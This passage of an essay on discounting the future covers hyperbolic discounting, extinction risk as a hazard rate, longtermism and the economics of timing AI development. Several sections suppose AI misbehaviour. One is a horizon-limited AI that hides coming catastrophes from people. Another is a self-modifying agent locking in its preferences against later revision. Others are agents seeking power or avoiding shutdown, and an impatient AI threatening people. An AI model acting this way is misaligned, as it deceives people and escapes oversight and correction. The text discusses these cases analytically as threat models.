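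Hyperbolic discounting reduces value steeply over short delays and more gently with each further year. One version divides value by 1 plus the delay in years. One person today then counts as much as 101 people a century from now, or 4,491 people 4,490 years from now, which is far fewer than a googol.

Yudkowsky objects that such curves cause time inconsistency, meaning that people's rankings reverse when only the date has changed. For example, if option A is worth 140 in 2011 and option B is worth 100 in 2010, A wins in 2008 by 35 to 33.3, but B wins in 2009 by 50 to 46.7. Over that year, B's delay falls from two years to one, which raises its value by half, while A's falls from three years to two, which raises its value by only a third. Someone might therefore pay a dollar in 2008 to secure A, then another in 2009 to get B back.

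A non-exponential curve has this defect only if its weights depend on delay, as Strotz recognised, though Yudkowsky attributes it to all non-exponential curves. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, written two months after Yudkowsky's post, Rasmusen (2008) explains that weights tied to calendar dates never cause reversals, whatever the shape of the curve. The last row of the table uses the same weights as the first but fixes them to dates.

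| How value is marked down | B, seen from 2008 | A, seen from 2008 | B, seen from 2009 | A, seen from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1 + years of delay | 33.3 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Divide by 1.05 for each year of delay | 90.7 | 120.9 | 95.2 | 127.0 |
| Divide by 1 + years after 2008 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 33.3 | 35.0 |

Rasmusen gives the example of planning for his eight-year-old daughter. He might discount at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her to become more patient. He can follow that plan without ever wanting to revise it. Reversals become possible only if he restarts the schedule each year, always applying 10% to the next seven years. HM Treasury's declining rates restart with each new appraisal, so in principle they could produce reversals.

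Fixing the weights to dates is reasonable when something about those dates explains the weights, as the daughter's age does here. It is much harder to explain why strangers should matter more in 2010 than in 2011, regardless of when anyone asks. That would be like disliking Mondays just because they are Mondays. It would also raise the question of Bruno again, because 1600 would need a weight too.

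Even constant rates can produce reversals if people also care how they will look back on their lives. Ray and colleagues describe a person of 30 who gives weight to both her present self and her self at 70. If the two selves count equally and each discounts both past and future at 2% a year, then at 30 she discounts at about 0.8% over the coming year but not at all between the years around age 50. When she reaches 50, she discounts at about 0.4% over the coming year, so she spends more than she had planned.

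Yudkowsky says that time inconsistency forces people to "wage war" on their future selves. A reader replied that the two selves merely have different goals, as two people might, and can avoid a war in the same ways. They can bargain, or the earlier self can make a commitment that someone else enforces. People do this when they join a savings plan that penalises them for stopping. If the person of 2008 foresees that the person of 2009 will undo the choice, paying the first dollar is pointless, so it is unlikely that both will pay.

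If an AI can rewrite itself, locking in its current preferences could be worse than letting its later selves disagree with them. A reader described an agent that gives full weight to benefits within a year, half weight to benefits within a century and none to anything later. The agent would always want to fix those periods to the current date so that its later selves could not change its plans. If it did so in 2008, it would have no reason to care about anything that happened after 2108, even when 2109 arrived.

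### A floor under the curve

Lloyd, who thinks that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save lives, accepts that a constant rate is indefensible. Under any such rate, there is some delay after which one life now outweighs a billion lives later, and he finds this extremely implausible however long the delay. A hyperbolic curve that falls towards zero leads to the same result after a longer delay. Lloyd therefore proposes a curve that levels off above zero. He argues that we have a general duty to save anyone and that nearness in time only adds to it, so the duty never falls below that minimum.

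Lloyd doesn't say how high the floor should be. A floor of one in a million would still let one person today outweigh nearly a million people in the far future. But a much higher floor would also fit his bunker example, in which a woman can save 5,000 people in five days or 6,000 in seventy years. Suppose that a life has a weight of 0.8 plus an extra 0.2 that shrinks at 5% a year. The later town then counts as about 4,840 people, so she still saves the nearer one, even though no one in the future counts for less than four fifths of a person today.

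A high enough floor therefore removes the explosive figures but not the inconsistency. Suppose both missiles are delayed by forty years, so that the smaller one fires in forty years and the larger one in 110. The nearer town now counts as about 4,140 people and the later one as about 4,810, so the woman should plan to save the later town. Forty years from now, however, she should save the nearer one. If she can disable the controls today to stop herself from switching, she has a moral reason to do it, even if she knows that she will always do her duty.

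Lloyd accepts this result and defends it with a story about two marriages. A man has inherited money for a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, and he wants the foundation to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia. An oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason to write a charter that permanently commits the money to the museum, although he will later have a strong reason to spend it on cancer research. He could also promise his first wife that the museum will keep the money, which would later oblige him to leave it there.

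The story shows that a good person's duties can change foreseeably, and that it may be right to limit one's own later choices. But the husband's duties change because he marries someone new. In the bunker, the only change is that both attacks are forty years closer. Lloyd can reply that closeness in time is itself a relation, like marriage. His defence of the reversal therefore depends on his case for special duties to people who are near in time.

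## What a zero rate means for the far future and for AI

When human extinction is at stake, the choice of δ alone can determine the conclusion. Yudkowsky asks whether a civilization spread across the Milky Way 100,000 years from now should count for 10^-2,227 times as much as our planet today, which is what a 5% rate implies. No civilization could be large enough to make up for that, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even a 0.5% rate shrinks the future civilization's value by a factor of more than 10^216.

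### Planning horizons and impatient machines

Yudkowsky's other example is an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He had met people who wanted to build one but couldn't make their mathematics work for an endless future, and who proposed an AI that plans only a thousand years ahead. Such an AI would accept an action that makes the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A planning horizon is a crude form of discounting that gives full weight to events up to a certain date and none to later ones.

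One of his readers replied that a horizon works better than this if the AI's goal is to give people the world they want. People don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so the AI must prevent the explosion to satisfy those alive in year 1,000. But this protects later people only as far as those within the horizon know and care about them. People living in year 1,000 might not mind an explosion in year 3,000, and the AI could keep them from finding out. Moving the horizon forward each year doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI may do something irreversible before the consequences fall within the horizon.

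In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant proposed giving AIs a steep discount rate. Patient agents save and invest, so they may eventually own almost everything, and people would struggle to control them by paying them. An impatient AI would spend what it earned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a conjecture by Alexander Turner and colleagues that lends this some support. The conjecture is that AI agents that barely discount future rewards tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

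Another participant answered that a machine much more powerful than people would get its way whatever its discount rate. The proposer also saw a danger in applying a steep rate to human welfare, because an AI that cared only about the near future could credibly threaten people with horrible things later. The proposer therefore suggested that the AI discount human welfare as people do and discount only its own rewards steeply. Developers may not want impatient AIs anyway. *Why wait?* (2026) treats a longer context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once, as a reduction in discounting, and notes that it can greatly improve performance on complex tasks.

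### Adding up an endless future

Designers are tempted to use a time horizon because undiscounted welfare over an endless future can be infinite, a problem Ramsey had also faced. A plan that gives every generation two units of welfare then has the same infinite total as a plan that gives every generation one, so an AI that maximises the total has no reason to choose the better plan.

An obvious remedy is to compare the plans date by date, since the first is always ahead. The philosopher Toby Ord is sympathetic to such methods but points out a weakness. A future that always has half as many people alive as another looks worse at every date, even though the same people may all eventually live in both, and live equally well.

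The problem also affects rankings that don't add up welfare. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking of endless streams of welfare can meet three conditions. First, if one generation gains and none loses, the ranking must count that as an improvement. Second, if two generations swap their levels of welfare, the stream's rank must stay the same. Third, if one stream ranks above another, a small enough change to either must not reverse their order. Discounting meets the first and third conditions but violates the second, which requires equal treatment. Anyone who insists on equal treatment must give up one of the other conditions or accept that some futures can't be compared.

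Yudkowsky told designers to solve the mathematics, and not to build an AI with finite goals if their own goals were not finite. One reader thought an AI's goals should have some upper limit, but pointed out that the limit need not come from discounting.

A constant yearly risk of extinction can also keep the expected total finite, even with no other discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that this holds unless the population growth rate exceeds the risk. At a risk of 0.18% a year, growth of 0.2% would make the total infinite again.

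### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Yudkowsky allows discounting for catastrophes, so the discount rate is still positive when δ is zero. That rate depends on the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a catastrophe after which the expected benefits or people no longer exist.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk over the next century of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6. If all of that risk were from extinction and it stayed constant, the hazard rate h would be about 0.18% a year. The rate of pure time preference, δ, and the hazard rate each reduce the weight of every further year by a fixed proportion, so they add. Humanity's expected future in discounted years is therefore 1/(δ + h).

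| Pure time preference (δ) | Expected future, in discounted years | Years added by removing all extinction risk for one century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 548 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 147 | 21 |
| 1.5% | 59 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.7 |

Lowering the discount rate δ from 5% to zero makes a safe century over a hundred times as valuable. But even at zero, a safe century adds only 100 years, because the same danger returns afterwards. If the hazard rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 1 in 10^79 chance of surviving the 100,000 years needed to fill the galaxy.

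An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 argued along these lines that the discount rate is not zero. Its author expected the risk to fall over two centuries and then settle at about 1 in 10,000 a year, because old threats remain, new technologies create new ones, and dangerous tools become easier to get. Humanity could then expect another 8,200 years and about a trillion more people. The author also calculated that saving one person today affects 93 later descendants, which strengthens the case for ordinary health charities. One reader doubted the figure of 93, because families may have more children after a disaster until the population recovers.

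Carl Shulman, whose time-travel argument had prompted Yudkowsky's post, disputed the assumption of constant risk in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022). He argued that if civilization survives the next few centuries, the risk probably falls close to zero. Settlements in space would not all perish together, better technology would stop pandemics, and well-designed AI could enforce treaties and contain dangerous AI. Shulman guessed that the risk would then be about one in a million per century, which implies an expected future of 100 million years. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that level of safety adds 100,000 years to the expected future, about twelve times the essay's estimate.

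Shulman also cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 1998 that we should discount the far future at the lowest plausible rate. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, give a short derivation. If the rate is r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂, and so on, the average weight on a benefit t years away is:

P(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

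When we average the weights given by different possible discount rates, the weights from high rates shrink fastest, so the lowest rate eventually dominates. If annual rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average weight after a century is 19%, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%. After a thousand years, the equivalent rate is 1.07%.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging the future value of an investment, instead of the present value of a benefit, leads to the opposite result, in which the highest rate dominates. Most economists who joined the debate came to accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, for various reasons. The puzzle doesn't arise for extinction, because humanity's overall chance of surviving to a given date is the average of its chances under each possible hazard rate.

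Uncertainty about the hazard rate can greatly change the expected size of the future. In one of Brody and Hughston's examples, the possible rates follow an exponential distribution that starts at zero, with low rates the most likely. If the hazard rate follows that distribution with a mean of 0.18%, the chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 1 in 183 instead of 1 in 10^79. The expected number of future years is then infinite, which brings back the problem that Diamond studied. These results depend almost entirely on how likely a near-zero hazard is, and nobody has data on that. The essay's author and Shulman could agree that δ is zero and still disagree about the size of the future by a factor of thousands.

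### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, that future people's welfare counts equally, and that some actions today can predictably affect them.

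In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord rejects pure time preference. He also leaves out the allowance for growing wealth, because the loss would be in lives. He keeps the allowance for catastrophe but expects the hazard rate to change over time. If an unusually dangerous period is followed by safer centuries, survival now is much more valuable than the table suggests.

A zero δ is only one premise of this argument. Another is that the expected future is vast, which depends on the hazard rate.

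The argument also depends on actions having lasting effects. One commenter on the 2022 essay imagined that ten billion people face a 10% risk of extinction this decade and no risk afterwards. An intervention that only postpones extinction by one second would add 317 years of human life in total, whereas removing the risk would seem to be worth an endless future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined the related worry that later events will wipe out the effects of what people do today. He found that the longtermist case holds if people maximise expected value and are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. People who reject that way of choosing can reject longtermism without discounting future lives.

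The argument about extinction also requires a view about people who may never be born. Some philosophers hold that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Yudkowsky's comparison with racial discrimination doesn't address this view, because both families in his example will exist, and one of them gets its water later. It doesn't follow that a family that never exists has lost anything.

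Many longtermists add an empirical premise, that AI is the greatest existential risk of this century. A leading argument for this premise is that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AIs with many different goals would seek power and might end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this shows AIs would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught. Turner and colleagues had shown mathematically that, in a certain sense, most possible sets of goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals.

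Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence tasked with curing cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models understand what people want, but a chat answer is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would act. Thorstad concludes that if the leading arguments for AI risk are doubtful, problems such as poverty and climate change become relatively more attractive to work on. Someone could accept that conclusion and still give every future person full weight.

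### Growth against extinction

Economists have begun to ask how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. In the simplest model, the discount rate turns out not to matter. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g but carries a probability h of killing everyone. If N people survive, they keep their higher consumption c forever. After T years of use, expected welfare is:

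W = e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/δ

Here u(c) is a person's yearly welfare. (Jones writes ρ for pure time preference and δ for extinction risk.) N/δ multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best choice of T. A lower δ increases the loss from extinction and the gain from higher consumption in the same proportion.

People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/h times a year's consumption. Jones puts the current American figure at about 6. If g is 10% and h is 1%, they should stop when it reaches 10. With an η of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one third. With an η of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, so they should stop after 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of 4%. If h is 2%, the threshold is 5, which is already below the current figure, so they should never start. The answer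 depends heavily on η but not on δ.

It returns in Jones's richer model, where consumption also grows without AI and adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. For an η of 2, the table shows the highest risk worth taking for an AI that makes consumption infinite.

| Benefit of AI | δ minus the birth rate = 1% | δ minus the birth rate = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.1% |
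| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |

With less discounting, infinite consumption justifies less extinction risk. The welfare it brings is finite, ordinary growth would make people rich anyway, and extinction would eliminate a future that counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, every later generation benefits, so less discounting justifies a much larger risk. This is partly because the birth rate is held fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%. In the model, the only alternative to using AI now is never having its benefits, though Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower.

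Ord generalised the simple result. Suppose a technology multiplies everyone's welfare at every future moment by k, and humanity survives its introduction with probability s. The gamble is worth taking if s × k is greater than 1. The discount rate cancels out, even if it changes over time. Population growth and later extinction risks also cancel out, provided the technology doesn't alter them. This surprised Ord, because the discount rate usually dominates such comparisons. At a rate of 1% a year, for example, a billion years of damage starting in 500 years counts as less bad than one year of the same damage today.

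The rule implies that a tenfold improvement in life would justify accepting almost a 90% chance of extinction. Ord finds that disconcerting, but notes that there may be safer ways to get the same benefits. Most people who worry about AI want to develop it more slowly, not give it up forever, and the discount rate matters again in that choice. Suppose nearly all the value comes after AI arrives, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving its introduction. At a δ of 1%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to more than 88%. At 5%, no improvement in safety could justify the delay. At zero, even a tiny improvement would justify it if the future at stake is long enough.

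The possibility of extinction may make people less patient. Growiec and Prettner separate a person's own risk of death from humanity's risk of extinction. A purely selfish person discounts for both. A family that cares equally about its descendants can ignore individual deaths if births replace them, but extinction would leave it no descendants. People who come to think extinction is more likely should therefore discount more and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk.

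The formula 1/(δ + h) shows how much depends on that exception. Suppose a project would permanently halve h, the yearly risk of extinction. With a δ of zero, as in their model, the project adds 548 expected years if the risk starts at 0.18% but only 100 if it starts at 1%, so greater danger weakens the case for it. With a δ of 1.5%, however, the gains are 3.4 and 10 discounted years, so greater danger strengthens the case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety.

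A low discount rate may not be enough to stop a race between developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a greater risk of catastrophe does not stop the competitors, however much or little they discount the future. The catastrophe would hit winners and losers alike, so the risk gives neither side a reason to let the other go first.

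### How fast to build advanced AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. Waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk, but people die of age and disease in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years or less.

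Adding a pure time preference of 3% lengthens the delay, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. But if life afterwards would be far better as well as longer, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

In 2003, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, counting everyone who might ever live. The 2026 paper recommends short delays even without discounting, so the two differ mainly in whose lives they count. One reader illustrated this by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people. Each person's odds are the same, but in the second case there are sure to be survivors who can have descendants. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations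 should prefer the second.

The benefit to people alive today can be enough to justify a large effort to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, at least 1% of GDP is justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

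Caring about the far future does not always favour slower progress. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that if dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress would still leave people at risk. Further progress can bring better protection, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

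Another approach is to limit the risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a cap on the monthly probability of catastrophe, alongside a limit on how long development may be delayed. A cap of 1% a month still allows a risk of about 11% over a year. In the paper's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research first reduces this to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough to meet both limits.

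Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, so the calculation doesn't require deciding how much AI services are worth in lives. It still requires a time horizon for the loss, because customers lose 13% of the value of AI services when it is measured over five years, but all of it when it is measured over two.
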